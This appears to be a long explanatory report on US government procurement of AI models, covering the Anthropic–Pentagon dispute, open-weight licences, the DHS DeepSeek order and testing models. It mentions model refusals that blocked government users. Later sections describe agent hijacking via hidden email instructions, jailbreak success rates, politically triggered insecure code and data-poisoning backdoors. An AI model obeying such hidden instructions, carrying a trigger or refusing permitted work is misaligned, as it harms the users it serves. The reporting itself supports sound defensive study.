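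The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", but the 2018 act before the D.C. Circuit covers manipulation by "any person", which is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile intent. The majority also saw the risk differently. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, so the judges considered it reasonable for the department to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. They rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

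The evidence of refusals is weaker than the majority's summary suggests. The California ruling describes only one case, in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security customers. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, but the agency had to wait for Anthropic to act, which supports the department's broader worry about depending on vendors.

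Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, an industry association, also complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and that Congress had other threats in mind.

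The case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, explains that the Pentagon can meanwhile keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work. The California judgment applies to the wider ban, including orders by civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department to stop using Claude.

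### What OpenAI agreed to instead

On the day Trump announced the ban, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department for classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the contract, which permits use for "all lawful purposes", nearly the same wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI still lists Anthropic's two prohibitions among its "red lines" and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

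OpenAI's published wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control", so the department could widen what is allowed by changing its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. The quoted text gives a date for one directive, on testing autonomous weapons, but none in the sentence on human control.

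OpenAI and the department strengthened the surveillance terms of their agreement on 2 March. The department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services at all. The terms cover deliberate tracking but do not clearly cover the accidental collection that worried Amodei.

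Anthropic had a stricter policy than OpenAI but no way of knowing whether anyone followed it. OpenAI has more practical means of noticing a violation. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that the company operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. OpenAI considers this enough to verify that the department respects its red lines, and it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. In an internal memo that later became evidence in the California case, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". Outsiders cannot test either view because they see neither the filters nor the classified work, but hosting the model at least gives a vendor something to check.

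These protections apply to the models supplied under the contract. OpenAI promises not to put those models on "edge devices" (hardware in the field), where they might control a weapon. But a military unit can download the company's open-weight gpt-oss-20b and run it on a laptop, with no OpenAI filter or employee involved.

### Without a vendor's veto

An agency using open weights would have avoided most of the department's problems with Anthropic. The developer has no contract to renegotiate and cannot take the model back. If the model refuses legitimate military questions, the agency can retrain it, as Scale AI did with Llama.

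Open weights do not remove every risk the department raised. A developer could plant unwanted behaviour in a model before publishing it, and the user would have to find it by testing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May. A downloaded model is largely a black box too, even though its weights are published. Open weights also do not protect users from their own government. Supply-chain orders can cover any software, so officials could order contractors to delete a downloaded model, just as they ordered them to stop using Claude.

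People who share Anthropic's worries have good reason to see the vendor's veto as a check that is lost when an agency uses open weights. If the law lags behind the technology, as Amodei argued about surveillance, a promise to use a model lawfully permits things that no legislature has considered. A vendor can object before the courts or Congress get involved, and its objection can make the matter public, as happened when a company refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use. An agency that downloads a model has nobody to negotiate with, so such a disagreement may never arise.

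The opposing argument is that Anthropic is unelected and should not decide how the military uses AI. A company can set poor limits or change them for commercial reasons, and soldiers may depend on a tool whose owner disapproves of the operation. Congress and the courts should set the limits instead, although they are slow and often lack access to classified work.

The dispute also showed that a vendor's veto is weak when the customer has alternatives. Within months the department had signed up other suppliers and moved most of its Claude work to them. One vendor's objection delayed and embarrassed the department but did not stop it from buying AI for the contested uses elsewhere. Open weights weaken this check further, because they guarantee an alternative even if every closed vendor refuses.

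### Privacy and working offline

The same trade-off arises with data, because a vendor cannot easily offer both complete privacy and independent supervision. OpenAI can verify that its limits are followed only because it operates part of the system, so the agency must trust OpenAI, through its filters and cleared staff, with some knowledge of the agency's work. In the national security version of Claude, a monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores. This protected the department's privacy but left Anthropic unable to check compliance with its policy.

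Privacy from the vendor depends on where the model runs. Open weights therefore matter most when no vendor will install a closed model on the agency's own network, or when the hardware is too small or too remote for the vendor's product. For example, a ship that loses its connection can't use models supplied under OpenAI's cloud-only agreement.

Running a model locally requires enough memory to hold its weights. Their size in bytes is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by the 8 bits in a byte. A model with 120 billion weights stored at 4 bits needs 60 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Raschka, so at 4 bits it would need 550 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of seven such GPUs.

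The total must also include working memory, which holds the software's intermediate results for each conversation. It grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users, so Ergo would need at least an eighth GPU. That is feasible in a data centre, but not on a laptop or in a vehicle. A unit in the field would have to use a much smaller model, which would put it further behind a closed cloud service than Raschka's six months.

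### When owning the hardware pays

A downloaded model has no subscription fee, but the agency pays for the hardware even when no one is using the model. A closed service usually charges by the token. Suppose an agency's hardware costs $300,000 a year, electricity and other running costs add $1 per million tokens, and a closed service charges $5 per million. The agency then saves $4 on each million tokens it processes in-house, so its own system is cheaper if it processes more than 75 billion tokens a year ($300,000 ÷ $4 per million).

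For a service with 75,000 users, as many as the Army's CamoGPT, this would be a million tokens per person per year, or about 4,000 on each of 250 working days. That is a few pages of text a day, which regular users could easily exceed but occasional users would not. If staff do all their work in an eight-hour day, the hardware must process more than 10,000 tokens per second on average, and more at busy times. The calculation holds only if $300,000 buys that much capacity.

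The result is sensitive to the assumptions. According to Willison, Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens for text sent to Kimi K3.1 Pro (input) and $10 for text the model writes (output). The average price is $5 if five-eighths of the tokens are input. Summarising long reports involves far more input than output, so the average is lower. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The table shows how the threshold changes when running costs stay at $1 per million tokens.

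| Assumptions | Fixed cost per year | Average price of the service, per million tokens | Tokens per year at which owning pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $300,000 | $5 | 75 billion |
| The same, with $400,000 for engineers | $700,000 | $5 | 175 billion |
| Summarising at Kimi's prices, 90% input | $300,000 | $2.80 | About 167 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5, five-eighths input | $300,000 | $10 | About 33 billion |

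Staff can easily cost more than the machines, and a small agency needs almost as many engineers as a large one. Sharing one system between several agencies would lower the cost for each, if their security rules permit it.

An agency can also rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of buying hardware. In September, Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30% of its list price. But open models are not always cheaper. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. These are commercial prices. A service on a secret network probably costs more because it needs separate infrastructure. That would make buying hardware worthwhile at a lower level of use.

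### Support and responsibility

A closed vendor often supplies staff as well as a model. OpenAI's agreement includes cleared engineers, who help the government, and safety researchers, who advise on the system. The Army's CamoGPT team had to provide a comparable service to tens of thousands of users with about eight people. An agency that wants such help with an open model can buy it from a company such as Palantir.

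An agency that contracts with a vendor still has to check the model. Before each new version of Claude went into use, the Defense Department and its cloud providers tested it themselves, and Anthropic only responded to their questions and requests. But a contract lets the agency hold the vendor to account. Mayer Brown explains that the government can terminate for default if a vendor fails to deliver what it promised, although it would have to show that the vendor materially breached its obligations. A wrong answer from a chatbot would not necessarily be a material breach, so the agency should specify in advance how accurate the system must be and who pays for correcting it.

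A developer that has only published its weights has made no such promise to the agency. A contractor that adapts the model can accept responsibility for its own changes, but may be reluctant to accept it for errors in a base model someone else trained. The contract therefore has to state who will investigate a failure when neither side knows whether the base model or the adaptation caused it. If an agency downloads and adapts the model without a contractor, its own staff have to find the fault, and the official who approved the system has no supplier to share the blame.

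## Checking the licence, the law and the country of origin

An agency that wants to use an open-weight model still has to check whether it is allowed to. The developer's licence may forbid the intended use or attach conditions. The government may also have banned the developer, and such a ban can extend to products that don't carry the developer's name. Compliance with a ban can be harder to check than compliance with a licence, because people outside the company that built a product may never learn which model it contains.

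### What the licences allow

Models with a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, are the easiest to adopt. Both licences were written for ordinary software and let anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose, including military use. The MIT licence only requires people who pass the model on to keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed, and gives users a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Both disclaim all warranties. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 with a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law.

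Other developers write their own terms. Meta's licence for Llama requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. It also prohibits certain uses, though Meta has exempted the defence work of the United States and some allies from those prohibitions. The 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License ended a user's rights if the user removed a safety guardrail without a suitable replacement. That would matter to a contractor that trains refusals out of a model, as Scale AI did with Llama.

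Chinese developers have used both kinds of licence. DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 under custom terms that prohibited any military use, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction. Alibaba's licence for the largest Qwen2.5 model requires a company to request permission if its product has more than 100 million monthly users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is the MIT text plus a requirement that commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, display the model's name. An agency's internal chatbot will not reach these thresholds, but the contractor or cloud company that supplies it might.

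A model built on another model can also be subject to the licence conditions of both. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1, and released it under the MIT licence. DeepSeek states in the documentation that the base model came under Meta's licence. An official who reads only the MIT licence would miss Meta's restrictions.

### Enforcing a use restriction against a military

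If an army ignores a licence, only the owner of the rights can sue. Critics of the use, or people harmed by it, cannot.

In the United States, a model's developer could not make the army stop infringing its copyright. Under federal law (28 U.S.C. 1498), the developer could only sue the government for money in the Court of Federal Claims. The same limit protects contractors who act for the government with its consent. Any award might be modest, because the developer would have to show what it lost through the misuse of a model it gives away.

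The developer might not own a copyright in the weights. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and it is unsettled whether weights qualify, because a training program calculates them. If they do not, the developer would have to enforce the licence as a contract and prove that the user had accepted it.

Licences are even harder to enforce against foreign armed forces. Meta said in 2024 that the Chinese military's use of Llama was unauthorised, but if Meta sued in an American court, China would probably claim sovereign immunity. Meta would also need evidence, and a developer cannot see how its model is used on a closed network.

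Use restrictions therefore mainly deter contractors. A large defence company usually has other business with the developer, and may have promised its government customer that it holds the necessary rights. A military unit that downloads a model directly risks less by breaking the restrictions.

### How the US government excludes a supplier

The main legal tool for banning a technology supplier from federal systems is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It grew out of a 2017 directive against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that investigates suppliers and products. The council can recommend exclusion, which stops agencies from buying a product, or removal, which makes them replace what they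 already have.

The council recommends orders, but the decision is made by the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies' systems. The supplier is normally notified before the decision and has 30 days to object. If an order is issued, the supplier can challenge it in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

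Each official covers different systems, so a product can be banned at one department and permitted at another. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order under this procedure, against the Swiss software company Acronis.

Hegseth used a different part of the same act against Anthropic. That part lets a department head make decisions about the department's own purchases without the council. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the D.C. Circuit read the act broadly and upheld his decision. The ruling probably makes it harder for other suppliers to win a challenge.

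Once an order is in force, contracting officers apply it under section 40.204-1 of the federal purchasing rules. The Department of the Treasury's *RFO Deviation Part 40* places the requirements there after a recent overhaul. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's buying, also hides banned products from its online store. This works well for a camera or an antivirus program, but an employee who downloads a free model doesn't use the store, so only the duty to remove banned products from agency systems applies to that copy.

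### The order against DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this procedure against DeepSeek in 2026. Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order is dated 24 July, but the public learned of it only when the Federal Register published a notice on 20 October. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) counts the 87 days to 19 October, when DHS filed the notice. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also describes the notice as disclosing an older order.

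Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes at length from the order, which requires civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to remove those they have or seek an exception. The order exempts the agencies' national security systems, such as classified networks, and systems for "compartmented" intelligence. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not restrict private companies or individuals outside their government work.

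An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It needs a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function, and should propose other ways to reduce the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, decides on the request. The notice doesn't make clear how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the notice was published. Agencies may have received the order in July, but a contractor who first read it in the Federal Register would then have been too late to help an agency prepare a request.

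China's foreign ministry objected on the day of publication. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and politicising trade and technology, and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Despite the headline, DeepSeek itself had not responded.

### What counts as a DeepSeek implementation

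The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" but doesn't define "implementation". The term could mean a deployed copy of a DeepSeek model or, to a programmer, working code for a method that DeepSeek invented. The table applies the wording to six kinds of product. Its last column is an interpretation, since neither DHS nor a court has ruled on these cases.

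| Product | Contains DeepSeek's weights | Sends prompts to DeepSeek | Likely position under the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app that passes questions to DeepSeek's servers | No | Yes | Covered |
| DeepSeek R1, unaltered, on an American cloud | Yes | No | Covered |
| Another company's fine-tuned version of R1 | Yes, altered | No | Almost certainly covered |
| A different model trained on R1's answers | No | No | Unclear |
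| A model that follows DeepSeek's published architecture | No | No | Unclear |
| Ordinary software written with DeepSeek's help | No | Only during development | Unclear, probably not intended |

The third row includes DeepSeek derivatives from well-known American companies. In 2025 Microsoft and the search company Perplexity each published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided, including ones that are politically sensitive in China.

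The fifth row could be very broad. Moonshot, a rival of DeepSeek, based the design of Kimi K2 closely on that of DeepSeek V3, so a strict official might extend the order to Moonshot's models. That seems excessive, because an architecture is a published idea and contains none of DeepSeek's trained weights. But a contractor who guesses wrong could lose a contract, so contractors will probably avoid doubtful cases.

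Even where the wording is clear, agencies may struggle to find the products. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies third-party uses as a major tracking problem.

### A Chinese service and Chinese weights

Most of the dangers DHS describes come from DeepSeek's hosted service. The department objects that the company's servers are in China, where the authorities have wide powers to access private companies' systems. It warns that opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information, that prompts may send sensitive government data to China, and that DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical security flaws.

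None of this applies when an engineer downloads the weights and runs them on an American server with no connection to DeepSeek, because the prompts stay on that server.

DHS's one reason that does cover downloaded models is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This concern is reasonable, but it calls for testing the model, whereas keeping prompts away from China requires controlling the network.

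Until an agency has removed every DeepSeek product, DHS encourages it in the order to monitor traffic in and out of its network and to look for data leaving. This would reveal an employee using the DeepSeek app, but not a copy of R1 on an agency server, which does not need to connect to China.

South Korea took a narrower step in February 2025, when its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek's service from government computers. The Korea Times attributes the decision to worries about data collection and leaks, which blocking the service addresses directly. Banning the weights as well is simpler to explain to staff, and an agency then does not have to prove that every local copy is isolated. However, the agency also loses models that it could have run without sending any data abroad.

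### Separate rules for defence

The DHS order does not cover military systems, but Congress had already acted on them. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems. The provision also names High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek, and bars contractors from using either company's AI in work on defence contracts, with waivers for purposes such as research. Bot Mutiny notes that the law also targeted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

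Homeland Security can withdraw or amend its own order, for instance as part of a bargain with Beijing, but the defence provision is a statute and stays in force until Congress changes it.

Defence buyers also have to check the Pentagon's "1260H list" of companies it regards as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. An earlier defence act has barred the department from signing contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026. From June 2027 it will also bar the department from buying other suppliers' goods or services that include listed companies' products.

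Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, is on the list of Chinese military companies. But in July 2026 the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* instructed contracting officers not to treat it as one on the basis of its listing. This removes one obstacle for contractors that want to use Qwen, but it does not approve the model. A military unit's security officers can still reject it, and other laws may still apply.

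A buyer would therefore be wrong about Alibaba after checking only the list, or about DeepSeek on a military system after checking only the DHS order. China's rules may soon change too. In October, according to Chan, Beijing proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, so buyers may be unable to lawfully obtain the successor to a model they can lawfully use today.

### GSA's exception for fully open models

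Civilian agencies face a further test of origin when they buy AI through GSA. The first draft of GSA's new contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It prohibited foreign AI and extended the ban to every component, including open-source models. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, GSA softened the clause in June. Contractors would have to "maximize the use of" language models under American jurisdiction and control, but could include incidental foreign components that introduced no risk of foreign control.

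GSA adopted a further revision, effective 19 October. It applies to AI that the government buys, and generally not to tools that contractors use internally. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that a main contractor need not pass the foreign-control requirements down for a fully open model, meaning one whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and data. The requirements do apply to open-weight models, for which the developer has published only the weights.

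Under this rule the Swiss model Apertus, with its published training data, should qualify for the exception, while Kimi and gpt-oss should not. This may make little difference for gpt-oss, because its developer is American. For foreign models, GSA appears to accept published data and code as a partial substitute for trust in the developer. That makes some sense, but the exception requires only that the material be available for inspection, not that anyone has inspected it.

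During the consultation, Nvidia objected to rules based on a model's origin. Its head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA partly agreed, and now applies the clause to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Andrews's principle suits the privacy risk, because a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it. It does not address the risk that a developer has trained something harmful into the weights.

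The clause makes the main contractor responsible for compliance and requires it to use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. The contractor must also report within seven days any material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate. A supplier could replace an American base model with a Chinese one without causing such a change, so this rule would not necessarily require the contractor to report the switch.

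### How Composer 2 lost its Chinese label

A supplier can obscure a model's origin without intending to deceive the government. In March 2026, for example, Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the popular AI programming tool Cursor, introduced a coding model called Composer 2. The launch announcement did not mention that another company had trained the base model.

A user soon noticed that an internal model identifier in Cursor's traffic referred to Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open base. He estimated that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, admitted that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake.

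Each step removed some evidence of where the model came from. Further training changed the weights, so the file no longer matched the one Moonshot had published. Anysphere then renamed the model and offered it only inside its own product, so customers could not compare its weights with Kimi's. That comparison would have been a good test of origin, because fine-tuning usually leaves much of the pattern in the base model's weights intact.

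The licence was not a reliable guide either. Anysphere earned far more than $20 million a month, the threshold above which Moonshot's licence requires a product to display Kimi's name. Robinson said Cursor had complied with its licence. Moonshot said Cursor had access to the model through an authorised commercial arrangement with Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models. A private agreement can replace the public terms and so remove the only notice a customer would have seen.

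Fireworks hosted the model, so the case does not suggest that Cursor's customers were sending their code to Moonshot. A federal buyer would still have had to consider the model's Chinese base. The DHS order names DeepSeek and not Moonshot, so it would cover Composer 2 only on the broadest reading of "implementations". GSA's clause is the more likely problem, because Moonshot has not published Kimi's training data. But a contracting officer who relied on the launch announcement would not have known to check.

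The Pentagon could face the same question. SpaceX, one of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply AI for classified networks, announced in April that it had secured the right to buy Anysphere for $60 billion. This shows that a defence supplier can acquire models with a foreign base through a takeover, though it does not mean that Composer 2 has run on any military system. After such a takeover, the supplier would need records of how each model was made.

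### What an AI bill of materials would record

An AI bill of materials is meant to provide such records. It extends the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that engineers search when someone discovers a flaw in one of them. The two main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, already have fields for models and datasets.

A useful entry for Composer 2 would name Anysphere as the developer, Kimi K2.5 as the base model, and Moonshot as the base model's maker. It would give the exact version of the base model and the licence or private agreement that covers it. It would also describe the data used for further training, the software that runs the model, and the company that hosts it. With that entry, an official could have checked Moonshot against every applicable ban in a few minutes.

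The entry should also contain a hash for each file of weights. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. An agency can use it to confirm that the file on its server is the one the supplier described. It can also search its machines for the hashes of known DeepSeek files, which would find copies even if someone had renamed them. The search would miss a copy that someone had fine-tuned or rounded to a lower precision, because either process changes the hash.

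A bill of materials depends on the supplier's honesty. If Anysphere had left Kimi out of one, as it did from the announcement, the document would still have looked complete. A contract can make a false entry a breach, which gives the supplier a reason to be careful. An agency could also ask for access to the weights so its own engineers can compare them with those of well-known models.

Some suppliers may not know a model's origins. A company that downloads a derivative from Hugging Face relies on the uploader's description, and several people may have altered the model before it was uploaded. Distillation, in which a model is trained on another model's answers, is even harder to trace because the two models may share no weights. Bot Mutiny reports that in September the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models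 in this way. Beijing rejects the allegation. If it is true, a full account of the Chinese models' origins would include American systems, but their developers would be unlikely to list them.

The supplier of a hosted product can change the underlying model overnight, so a list that was accurate when the agency signed the contract may be wrong a month later. An agency that runs its own copy avoids this problem. Even then, an accurate list identifies the base model but does not show whether its developer trained a backdoor into it.

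## Testing a downloaded model for hidden behaviour and weak security

A buyer who knows which model a product contains can test how that model behaves. The model may follow malicious instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email or a report. It may give biased or insecure answers on certain subjects because of how its developer trained it, even if nobody intended that result. Someone may also have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

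These faults call for different tests and responses. An agency can often manage the risk from an easily manipulated model by limiting what it is allowed to do, whereas a backdoor is a reason to reject the model and investigate its supplier. Neither a pass nor a fail on a security test shows whether a model was sabotaged.

### What a buyer can do with the weights

Someone who holds the weights can test the model itself, without the filters that surround a hosted service. The copy stays the same between tests, so a second team can check the first team's results. The developer doesn't see the testers' questions. Testers can also record the model's internal calculations and retrain a copy to see which behaviours persist.

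Scanning the file for malware is separate from testing the model's behaviour. Some older file formats for weights can carry code that runs when an engineer loads the file. The newer safetensors format removes that danger by storing only numbers and their labels, but the numbers can still produce harmful behaviour. A malware scan would therefore address only part of the DeepSeek order's concern about "malware or other security vulnerabilities".

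### Agents that obey the wrong person

An AI agent that sorts a user's email has to read messages from strangers. If a message contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, the agent may follow it, which security researchers call agent hijacking. This can happen because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one sequence of tokens.

The best-known measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute, NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked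 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. In the same evaluation, DeepSeek agents leaked two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American agents (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around the model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Jailbreaking matters less to most agencies than hijacking, because their staff are not usually the attackers and many of them want fewer refusals.

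The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so DeepSeek's servers cannot explain the difference. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that the results show weak safety training but no malicious behaviour. Hartford, who publishes open models with their refusals removed, adds that CAISI should have included older American models for comparison. This is a fair criticism, since older models would have helped to show whether DeepSeek's weakness was related to its being Chinese or simply reflected less safety work. Whatever the cause, an agency using the model faces the same risk that its agent could email a password to a stranger.

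A later Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a hijacking test in a simulated office, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, CAISI used a practice set to pick the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, then measured that attack's success on new scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

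CAISI then used an automated system to write new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. The closed models also had their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would if an agency installed it without adding its own. Some of the closed models' advantage may therefore come from filters that an agency could add itself.

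Testing with tailored attacks can give very different results from testing with existing ones. In an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI found that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, so testing helps a buyer choose, but even the best model needs limits on what it can do without a person's approval.

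Official results are scarce for other recent Chinese models. CAISI (2026) measured the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro but published no hijacking results alongside those measurements. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on cyber-attack capability, as does CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates the GLM-5.3 assessment to 17 September. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS complained in June that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. CNAS wants results within 72 hours and a classified testing programme at the Energy Department.

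Seventy-two hours is enough for automated hijacking tests but not for a serious search for backdoors. Old results can also mislead. CNAS applied the 12-fold figure to DeepSeek-based agents in general, although CAISI had measured it on models from 2025. Civilian buyers may get more timely help from CAISI, which will support evaluations during procurement for USAi, GSA's AI platform, under an agreement listed by NIST.

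### Worse code for Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike looked for a subtler fault in DeepSeek R1. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and introduced each with a sentence describing whom the code was for, such as a financial institution in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The description had no bearing on the task. They paired each task with 121 versions of the introduction and sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They ran the original weights directly to exclude any filters in DeepSeek's app or online service.

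CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no political trigger, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. In a separate trial, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left the administrator's page, with its user data, open to anyone. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

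The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Each version of the introduction produced 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than at the baseline rate. If the responses were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance in about 3% of comparisons, so CrowdStrike could expect a few among its 120 altered introductions. The broader pattern is more persuasive because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

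CrowdStrike used another language model to grade the code. On a sample of 85 responses, the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy, measured against a human's assessment. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between topics. Grading errors could create a difference only if the model graded code that mentioned Tibet more harshly.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its written reasoning often contained a full plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. Because there was no outside filter, the refusal had to come from the weights.

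CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things. That association could then have affected unrelated work such as coding, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. This explanation is only a possibility, but it shows how a model could behave as if it had a backdoor without anyone having planted one.

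The same bias appeared, often more strongly, in the smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Llama on R1's answers, so using an American base model does not rule it out. A buyer can test for similar effects by changing only the names of places, organisations or people in its own tasks and comparing the results. A defence agency would need to include the countries and units it deals with, which a public benchmark is unlikely to cover.

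### A backdoor from 250 documents

An outsider could sabotage a language model because developers train these models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The outsider could post documents in which a rare phrase comes before some unwanted behaviour, and hope that the developer includes them in the training data, an attack called data poisoning.

Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish,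 so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

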